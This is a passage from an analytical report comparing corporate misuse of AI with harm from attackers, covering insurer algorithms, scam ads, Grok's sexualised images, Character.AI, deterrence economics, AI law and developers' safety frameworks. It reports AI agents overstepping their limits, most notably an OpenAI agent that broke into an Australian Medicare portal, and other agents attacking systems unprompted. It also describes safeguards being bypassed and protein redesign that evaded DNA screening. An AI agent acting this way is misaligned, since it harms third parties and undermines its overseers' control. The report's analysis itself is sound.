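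The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed against such denials won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. The 90 per cent figure covers only appealed denials, so critics are wrong to call it an error rate, as they often do. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals would provide very little evidence about the other 99,800 denials, because patients with the strongest cases are presumably the most likely to appeal.

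A high reversal rate is not unique to this algorithm either. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients who appealed won more than 80 per cent of the time. Insurers made many of those decisions without nH Predict. The figures are good evidence that insurers wrongly refuse a lot of care, but not that an algorithm is the reason.

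According to internal documents, the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length predicted by its algorithm, nH Predict. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If a patient needed 30 days and the algorithm predicted 20, an employee had a strong reason to follow the prediction. UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict as a guide and bases its coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria.

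A US Senate subcommittee also investigated, and its majority staff reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing fits the claim that automation increased denials, but a desire to save money could have led the company both to tighten its rules and to buy the software.

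In 2025 a federal judge allowed breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed and dismissed several others. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, which may show how often employees overruled it. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over a system that allegedly let doctors reject insurance claims at about one a second. It is plausible but so far unproven that AI contributed to these denials.

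### Scam advertisements on Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, profits from scammers, who are among the external attackers that some people consider a larger threat than companies. The Reuters report *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (November 2025) cites internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

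Meta's AI advertising system chooses what to show people based on their past behaviour, so someone who clicked on a scam advert was likely to see more. Another AI system estimated how likely an advertiser was to be a fraud. Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if that estimate was at least 95 per cent, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold.

Meta needed some threshold for bans, because a lower one would punish more honest businesses. If it banned 100 advertisers whom an accurate system rated 90 per cent likely to be frauds, it would remove 90 frauds and ten innocent companies. But Meta earned money from every advertiser it kept, including the frauds. According to one document, the team that vetted advertisers was also not allowed to take action costing more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue.

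Meta said the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and denied that the 0.15 per cent figure was a firm limit. It also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half. The US Virgin Islands sued the company in December 2025. The internal documents are strong evidence of what Meta knew, but they do not settle whether it broke the law.

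The $16 billion is also Meta's expected revenue, not the victims' losses. Those losses could well be larger, since scammers who pay for advertisements expect to take more than they spend. AI probably increased the losses by finding likely victims, though scammers advertised in newspapers long before AI. Better use of AI might have reduced the harm, because Meta's own software had flagged many of the advertisers. The case belongs on both sides of the comparison, because external attackers ran the scams and a lawful firm sold them access to victims.

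### Grok's images

Users and Elon Musk's company xAI also shared responsibility when people on the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The requests multiplied at the end of December 2025, and Grok posted many of the resulting images publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers people in revealing clothing as well as nudity, and it does not separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures. The number of people Grok depicted without their consent is therefore unknown, but clearly large.

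Users requested the images, and many wanted to humiliate someone. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content, then given these users a tool with weak safeguards and a public audience. In early January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the abuse but also made the feature a reason to subscribe. About a week later it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

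Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Opening an investigation does not establish a violation, but the images themselves are evidence of what the system did. People could already fake such pictures with editing software or specialised apps, but AI added to the harm by making them faster and with less effort, and by posting them in a reply beneath the victim's own post.

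### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself, sued the company. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that encouraged a romantic relationship and did not get him help when he talked about suicide. Other families filed similar suits, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

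In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the Florida case. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits, so no trial tested whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

The conversations could not have happened without AI, but it is much harder to know whether the children would have lived without it, because suicide usually has several causes. Character.AI had a commercial reason to keep users talking, but no reason to want any of them to die. If the company knew that its characters were harming vulnerable teenagers and kept them available for the sake of growth, that was corporate misuse, but if it did not know, it was negligent at most.

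On 12 October, Futurism reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Users' private conversations became an asset that creditors might want to sell, and TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

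### A breach without a motive

Harm caused by a firm's AI is not always corporate misuse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

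The breach looks like an accident caused directly by a company's own AI agent. Nothing in the account of the breach suggests that a criminal sent the agent, which would have made this an attack, or that an OpenAI manager sent it to collect valuable health records, which would have made it corporate misuse. Nor does anything suggest that OpenAI stood to gain. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

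That description could change with more evidence about what people at OpenAI knew. If a company sees an agent break into other systems and releases it anyway because a delay would cost money, it has accepted a risk to outsiders for its own gain. The Uber managers who left their car's emergency brake switched off made a similar choice. The three months before the government found out need a separate explanation. Even if an agent breaks into a portal by accident, a company that knows about it and doesn't disclose it is making a choice.

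### What the incident databases count

Individual cases cannot show whether firms or attackers do more harm, because someone has to choose which cases to include. Several organisations try to collect cases systematically. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and the press, and its editors record who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Researchers at MIT run a tracker that uses a language model to sort the same incidents by cause and type of harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news reports.

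None of these incident trackers publishes comparable figures for the share of incidents involving lawful firms and the share involving attackers. The AI Incident Database defines a "deployer" as whoever used the system, which includes scammers as well as insurers. The MIT tracker has a category for malicious actors but none for companies that harm people for profit. Such cases may appear under discrimination, misinformation, privacy or unsafe systems, alongside honest mistakes. The OECD's monitor describes the harm and the people affected in more detail than the motives of those responsible.

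In early 2026 TIME reported, using data from the databases, that recorded cases of malicious actors using AI, notably for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Some of that growth is probably real, given the AI-aided attacks that developers have described, but better reporting and greater press interest would also raise the count.

Even an accurate count of incidents can misstate how much of the harm each group causes. Suppose a database contained nine scams that cost $1 million each and one company's pricing scheme that cost $1.3 billion, to use invented figures. Attackers would be responsible for 90 per cent of the incidents but less than 1 per cent of the losses. If one attack killed thousands of people, the count would understate attackers' share of the harm just as badly.

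Reporting bias hides much of the harm companies do. A fake video of a politician is easy to recognise and makes a good story, whereas a renter who pays an extra $25 a month cannot know that software raised the rent. The evidence in the RealPage and UnitedHealth cases became public only because journalists and lawyers spent years looking for it. AI developers also publish reports on the criminals and spies they catch, but have little reason to publicise harm done by paying customers.

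Other biases make companies' share of recorded harm look too large. A famous company attracts reporters and lawyers, and an allegation against it can enter a database years before a court decides whether it is true. One lawsuit may produce dozens of articles. Successful spying draws no complaint, a business may conceal that hackers robbed it, and many fraud victims are too embarrassed to tell anyone. Nobody knows whether the records omit more harm by companies or by these other actors.

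## How well law and markets restrain firms, and what restrains attackers

Victims can sue a firm, regulators can fine it and customers can leave it, but none of this deters a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. This difference is the most serious objection to the claim that corporate misuse is the larger threat, because the law may restrain most firms however obedient their AI agents become. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept much of this objection in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, although they want law-following AI in government. They write that an AI agent has no innate fear of punishment, but that when private users employ AI henchmen to cause harm, law enforcement and civil suits "can likely provide a significant guardrail".

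### When a penalty deters

Economists often treat a firm's decision to break the law as a calculation. A penalty deters the firm if

p × F > G

Here G is what the firm gains from the offence, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and F is everything it then loses. Suppose a fraud would earn $100 million and one fraud in three comes to light, the rate that Dyck, Morse and Zingales inferred from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. The penalty has to exceed $300 million, because a firm that committed three such frauds would gain $300 million and, on average, be punished for only one.

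The $300 million includes any money the firm has to give back. If a court made the firm return only the $100 million, its expected loss would be $33 million and the fraud would still be profitable. Delay also weakens a penalty. If the firm can earn 7 per cent a year on its money and pays ten years after the fraud, the penalty would have to be about $590 million to deter it equally well.

Making an offence unprofitable may not be enough if the harm is much larger than the gain. In *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, Wehrly gives the economists' standard that the expected total penalty should ideally equal the offence's cost to society. If the $100 million fraud did $400 million of harm, the penalty would have to be $1.2 billion.

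### What exposure costs a firm

The best data on real penalties come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 firms against which American authorities took action for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Only 231 had to pay a fine or civil settlement, and the average legal penalty across the sample was $23.5 million.

Firms lost much more on the stock market, where their value fell by 38 per cent on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was a correction as investors learned what the firms had been worth. Expected legal penalties accounted for about 9 per cent of the loss. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the firms only on worse terms.

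For each dollar of inflated value, an exposed firm lost on average that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. The table applies those averages to a firm that inflates its value by $100 million and has a one in three chance of exposure.

| What the firm loses if caught | Total | Expected loss | Does it exceed the $100 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
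| The inflated value | $100 million | $33 million | No |
| The inflated value and legal penalties | $136 million | $45 million | No |
| The inflated value, legal penalties and reputation | $407 million | $136 million | Yes |

On these figures, the market would have deterred the fraud even though the courts would not have. Yet Dyck and his co-authors estimate that about a tenth of large public companies commit fraud in an average year. One likely reason is that a chief executive who decides to cheat can collect a bonus or sell shares while the price is high, leaving shareholders to bear most of the loss later.

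Reputation also protects some victims better than others. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties cost them, so they lost little more from damage to their reputations. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

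An investor misled by a company's false accounts has good reason to avoid that company in future. People who live next to a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Many victims of corporate AI are in the same position as the factory's neighbours. The women whose photographs Grok altered did not have to be xAI's customers, and a landlord's investors lose nothing when software raises the rent. Legal penalties have to provide nearly all the restraint on harms like these.

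### Fines, repeat offenders and prosecutions

Legal penalties have grown since the period Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied. Violation Tracker, a database run by the research group Good Jobs First, records fines, criminal penalties and major settlements that companies have paid in the United States. Mattera and Standaert (2024), in *The High Cost of Misconduct*, report that these payments have totaled more than $1 trillion since 2000. Annual payments rose from around $7 billion at the start of the century to more than $50 billion in recent years, about a fourfold increase after inflation.

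Some of the penalties were very large. Volkswagen paid more than $25 billion for cheating on emissions tests. The bank Wells Fargo set such high sales targets that many employees opened accounts in customers' names without their knowledge, much as AI agents in the experiments broke rules to reach a target. The first fines, in 2016, totaled $185 million, but the scandal eventually cost the bank more than $8 billion.

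Mattera and Standaert nevertheless argue that companies regard fines as little more than "a cost of doing business". They note that 24 companies have each paid at least $1 million in 50 or more separate cases. Bank of America has the most, with 225. The record is bad, but a database of penalties contains only offences that happened, so it can't show how many the threat of a fine prevented. Large banks also have many customers and subsidiaries, and much of what Bank of America paid was for the conduct of Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, which it had taken over.

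The leniency agreements are harder to defend. In more than 500 criminal cases, the Justice Department let a company avoid a guilty plea in return for a payment and, usually, a promise to reform. Several companies, including Boeing, HSBC and Deutsche Bank, broke the law again and received another agreement. According to Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, 15 per cent of the department's agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders. The threat of prosecution does little to deter a company that expects another agreement.

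Most organisations convicted in US federal courts are small. The courts sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Two-thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 per cent were publicly traded. The median fine was $500,000. If the chance of detection were one in three, a fine of that size would deter an offence that gained the firm up to about $167,000.

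Prosecutions have fallen under presidents of both parties. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, counts 304 corporate prosecutions in 2000 and 80 in 2024. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) shows a similar decline for white-collar crime as a whole, from 10,269 prosecutions in 1994 to 4,332 in 2024, of which only 44 were against corporations. TRAC's corporate count is lower than Public Citizen's because it leaves out environmental offences, which account for many corporate convictions.

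Enforcement has weakened further since then. The law firm Gibson Dunn puts recoveries in corporate criminal cases at $4.4 billion in 2025, down from about $8.5 billion in 2024 (*Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*). Public Citizen found that the Trump administration cancelled at least 162 enforcement actions against companies in its first year, sparing 18 companies $3.1 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026). By October 2026 the group's count had reached 205 corporations, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*.

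### Where deterrence breaks down

Each part of the formula can fail to restrain firms. If the harm is lawful, F is close to zero unless the firm's reputation suffers. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software probably broke no law, so better detection would not have led to a fine.

If victims can't trace the harm to its cause, p, the chance that a firm is caught, is close to zero. A tenant sees the rent but not the software that recommended it, and a patient whose insurer stops paying may not know that an algorithm predicted the discharge date. Even when lawyers trace the harm, the firm may pay much less than it gained. The RealPage settlements would repay only about 4 per cent of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies. Some of that increase may have been lawful, but at that rate of repayment, breaking the law would be profitable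 even if the authorities caught every offender.

A firm also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $1 billion of assets takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But bankruptcy limits the firm's loss to its assets, so it expects to lose only $1 million, and a $10 million precaution that removed the risk would cost the firm more than it saved. Small firms reach this limit sooner. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was just over $32 million, which would cover little of the damages if courts awarded them for many deaths. This failure of deterrence matters most for the rare disasters that people usually associate with terrorists.

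Firms can also influence the rules and how strictly the authorities enforce them, whereas terrorist groups have no comparable way to get the law changed in their favour. The makers of leaded petrol gained such influence by paying for the government's research. Public Citizen's *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* reports that companies that benefited from the cancelled enforcement actions have given $210.5 million to political causes allied with the president, though the donations don't prove that any company bought leniency.

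### The law on firms that use AI

Laws on fraud, product safety and competition apply to firms whether or not they use AI. Legislators have begun to add rules for cases these laws may miss.

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. It applies whether distortion is the aim or the effect, so a firm can't defend itself by saying it only wanted to make a sale. The simulated agent that sold a potentially lethal cleaning product without mentioning the danger would probably have violated the ban. An undisclosed $75 fee might not count as significant harm, even if the agent charged it to a million customers.

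The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small businesses. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million, which is enough to deter a violation that would gain it about €23 million if the chance of detection is one in three.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set health insurance prices, were due to apply from August 2026. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

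Two US states have restricted pricing software. Since December 2025, New York has banned residential landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from competing landlords and recommends what to charge. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to rule out at the outset that the firms acted independently. Neither law would clearly cover the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which kept prices high without an agreement or shared software.

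California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job at a frontier developer is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

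These protections are narrow. An engineer at an insurance company who discovers that its software wrongly cuts off care has to rely on general employment law, as does a salesperson at an AI developer. SB 53 does not list independent evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so it may not protect the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies with billions in revenue.

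### Proposals and a lawsuit against developers

Members of the US Congress have drafted stronger rules, but none is law. One draft is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

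Liability for a model's unintended actions would help in cases like the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal, because the victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant it to happen. It would help less when a firm buys a model and tells it to cheat, since the model would be doing what its user intended. Developers might also have too few assets to pay the damages unless they were required to carry insurance.

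Insurance may not cover the worst cases. Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 registration document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The passage appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

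Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a court order rather than damages, to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Their evidence includes warnings about the technology from the companies' executives and a list of incidents in which AI agents attacked other organisations' systems without being instructed to.

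An order to stop would take effect before the harm, so it avoids the weakness of penalties larger than a company can pay. Courts seldom go that far, though, and private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they have themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test if it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the practice, which gives the groups an argument, though not a certain one. Because the suit concerns what developers build, even a win would not stop an insurer or a landlord from misusing the models already on sale.

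### What restrains attackers

A suicidal attacker doesn't fear punishment but may well fear failure. An attack is worth attempting, from the attacker's point of view, if

q × V > C

where q is the chance of success, V is the value the attacker places on it, and C is the cost in money, effort and the risk of arrest beforehand. Governments can do little about V. Most of what protects the public either lowers q or raises C.

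A lack of skill restrains attackers, and AI did not remove that restraint for the novices in Active Site's trial. Scarce materials also restrain attackers, and the sellers can check who is buying.

Those checks have serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A year later, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that coded for them. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Experts in one of the surveys described earlier expected much of the epidemic risk to disappear if screening became mandatory and models' safeguards became harder to bypass.

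Those safeguards have improved, but attackers can often get around them. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every model it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Someone with a downloadable model can train it to stop refusing.

Police and intelligence services often learn of plots from informants, intercepted messages or a worried relative. An attacker who gets advice from a chatbot needs fewer accomplices, so fewer people can give the plan away. The chatbot's developer may see the conversation, but that helps only if the company acts. OpenAI had banned the Canadian school shooter's account months before the attack but had not told the police. Enforcement against attackers also depends on political priorities. *Trump’s Justice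 Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* (Morales and Armstrong, 2026) found that the department abandoned terrorism cases, among others, in the first six months of the president's second term.

States have more to lose. A government that launches a major attack risks sanctions, retaliatory cyberattacks or war, so the formula for firms applies to it fairly well. Here p is the chance that the victim can identify the attacker, which is high for a missile strike and much lower for a computer intrusion or an epidemic that might have begun naturally. A state already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, resembles a firm with few assets, because its enemies have little left to take short of war.

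### Which restraints AI weakens faster

AI has weakened the restraints on computer crime fastest. The need for skill used to be the main obstacle, but the attacks that Anthropic has described show that AI agents can now supply much of that skill. The restraints on biological attacks have weakened less, because AI can't supply the materials or manual skill.

Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI's largest effect inside firms has been to make employees less likely to refuse. Its effect on detection is smaller. At the 27 per cent detection rate estimated earlier for a firm with no employees to expose it, the expected loss in the inflated-accounts example would fall from $136 million to $110 million, still slightly more than the gain. At the 20 per cent rate estimated for health care, it would fall to $81 million, making the fraud profitable.

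Governments could reverse that. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, a total loss of more than $500 million would deter the fraud again, and a law requiring firms to keep their AI agents' logs would raise the detection rate. In the United States, the fall in enforcement since 2024 has probably weakened deterrence more than AI has so far. Restraints on attackers are harder to restore, because nobody can recall a capable model once people have downloaded it. A firm that uses the same model still has assets that a court can take.

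## Whether AI safety work neglects corporate misuse

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangers they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such a framework in 2025. If people working on AI safety take corporate misuse seriously, these documents should mention it as something that either a customer or the developer itself might do.

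### What the safety frameworks cover

The three companies with the strongest public models all limit their safety frameworks to extreme harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks and defines misuse as harm done by "threat actors".

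Developers also have to follow California's SB 53 and, if they have signed it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both, and the description of the EU code below is based on that document.

| Framework or law | What it covers | Could a corporate customer acting for profit fall within it? | Could the developer itself? |
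|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Only if its use could lead to a catastrophe | Yes, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Only if the harm is extreme and passes four other tests | Partly: the most dangerous models need protection from malicious insiders |
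| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Possibly, if it manipulates people on a large scale | Hardly: the safeguards against misuse are required only for external use |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Possibly, through a campaign to manipulate public opinion | Mainly if a model used internally evades oversight |
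| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Only in unusual cases | Yes, because the law covers internal use |

None of these categories describes a company that cheats its customers. OpenAI's five tests exclude such a case, because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

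If landlords used a frontier model to do what RealPage's software allegedly did, the harm would be plausible, and economists have measured a similar harm. But even at the highest estimate of $3.8 billion a year, the extra rent would take more than 50 years to reach $200 billion. Landlords were already using pricing software before 2021, and a court can order refunds.

Some corporate harms could meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or lower cost, and its dollar threshold doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident. A million firms that each used AI to take $200,000 from the public would together take $200 billion. A slow harm can also qualify if it is irreversible, like the damage from lead.

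SB 53 is harder to apply to diffuse harm because the deaths or losses must come from one incident. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly ended care for thousands of patients and 60 of them died, a lawyer would have to argue that thousands of decisions were one incident. The law covers theft by deception only when an AI agent commits it without meaningful human supervision, so the same fraud ordered and supervised by a manager would seem to fall outside that part of the definition.

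Legislators also exempted risks that would reduce the value of equity, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Lost equity value is the loss most often used to measure corporate fraud, and the exemption would exclude all the losses that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated.

AI developers themselves receive more attention. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, companies should restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with it. This recommendation addresses a danger close to the one Forethought described, in which a chief executive uses obedient models to seize power.

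Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone, though it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff. But the chief executive and one other official normally decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board and an independent trust see the assessments afterwards, and the trust can demand an outside review.

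### What customers may not do

Anthropic leaves less extreme harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Usage policies apply to paying customers, and they forbid much of what a dishonest company might want to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban fraud, so the seller of the lethal cleaning product would probably have violated either company's rules. OpenAI also bans using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

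OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance, housing and employment without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to check decisions that affect consumers in these areas. A company can easily meet such rules formally while discouraging its reviewers from overruling the AI. Employees at a UnitedHealth subsidiary could overrule its algorithm, but according to internal documents they risked discipline for straying even slightly from the algorithm's predictions.

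The developers' threat reports mostly describe criminals, spies and propagandists, but a few lawful firms also appear. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company that used OpenAI's models in a covert influence campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, though the victim was Anthropic itself. The Chinese dating-app studio described earlier comes closest to ordinary corporate misuse, because it deceived its own paying customers.

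Developers choose which misuse cases to publish, so their reports can't show how often lawful firms break the rules. An insurer that uses a model to justify bad decisions is also harder to spot than a network of fake accounts, because each request may look like routine office work.

Government researchers have a similar focus. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme on cybercrime, impersonation and scams. It calls AI a powerful tool for individuals, companies "and – unfortunately – for criminals too", which treats companies and criminals as separate groups.

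### Why the frameworks leave ordinary firms out

The best-documented reason is the high threshold for harm. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The first version of its framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, which could have covered a company that manipulates its customers. OpenAI dropped that category in 2025 because it did not meet the new criteria. OpenAI still uses the framework to guide its decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks.

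A more cynical explanation is that developers write the frameworks and companies are their customers. Developers do write them, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A danger that developers left out could therefore be missing from the law as well.

There is much less evidence that developers left corporate misuse out to please customers. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn in *The PPOu Framework* that employees who think their company wants to release a product may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to bioweapons too, and developers do test for those. The UK institute's crime programme has the same gap even though the institute doesn't sell models, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

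Habit may explain more of any neglect. Goldstein and Sastry point out that researchers can only assess misuses that somebody has thought of, and suggest finding them by consulting experts and past incidents. The UK institute consults specialists in national security and serious crime. A specialist in insurance fraud or competition law might suggest different tests. Outsiders may also make clearer villains, as critics sometimes say, but nobody appears to have tested whether that influences what researchers study.

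Corporate misuse is also harder to prevent by filtering requests. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for help spreading a deadly virus, so a developer can block such requests without losing many honest customers. But the company in Petrova and Burden's simulation asked only for maximum revenue, and a filter that blocked that instruction would also block many legitimate businesses. To prevent the harm, a developer has to control what the agent does with an ordinary instruction, which is a different kind of safeguard. This would be a sensible reason to treat the two threats separately, but not to ignore either.

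### What the largest companies disclose

Companies could make corporate misuse easier to study by publishing the risks of their own AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do. The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, using 539 public documents that included an annual report from every company. An AI model searched the relevant passages for any of 24 risks, and people checked its findings for each company.

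Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent did not, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent. A random sample of 100 companies represents the other 900, so each sampled company counts nine times. The estimate therefore implies that about 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged no AI risk (32 + 9 × 65 = 617 companies out of 1,000).

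| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| AI systems that fail to perform reliably | 18% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Harm from interactions between AI agents, including collusion | 1% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |
| Competition that makes AI less safe | 0% |

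Collusion, as at the German petrol stations, is among the best-measured harms from companies' use of AI, but only one of the 100 companies acknowledged the category of risk that includes it. The companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts consider most severe than other risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies free to choose which risks to report will report those to their own finances and neglect those to the public, and the study's results fit that pattern.

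The study measures what companies say, so it can't show what they do. A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing. Of the largest 100, 71 reported taking some action on AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample. The researchers invited companies to correct the record, and 16 replied.

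Saeri and colleagues say that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but had no influence over the analysis or reporting.

The list of 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which combines 74 earlier classifications, has no category for a company that knowingly uses AI against its customers or workers. Parts of that problem appear under fraud, privacy, discrimination and inequality, so a company can acknowledge discrimination by faulty software without considering whether its managers might keep the software because it saves money.

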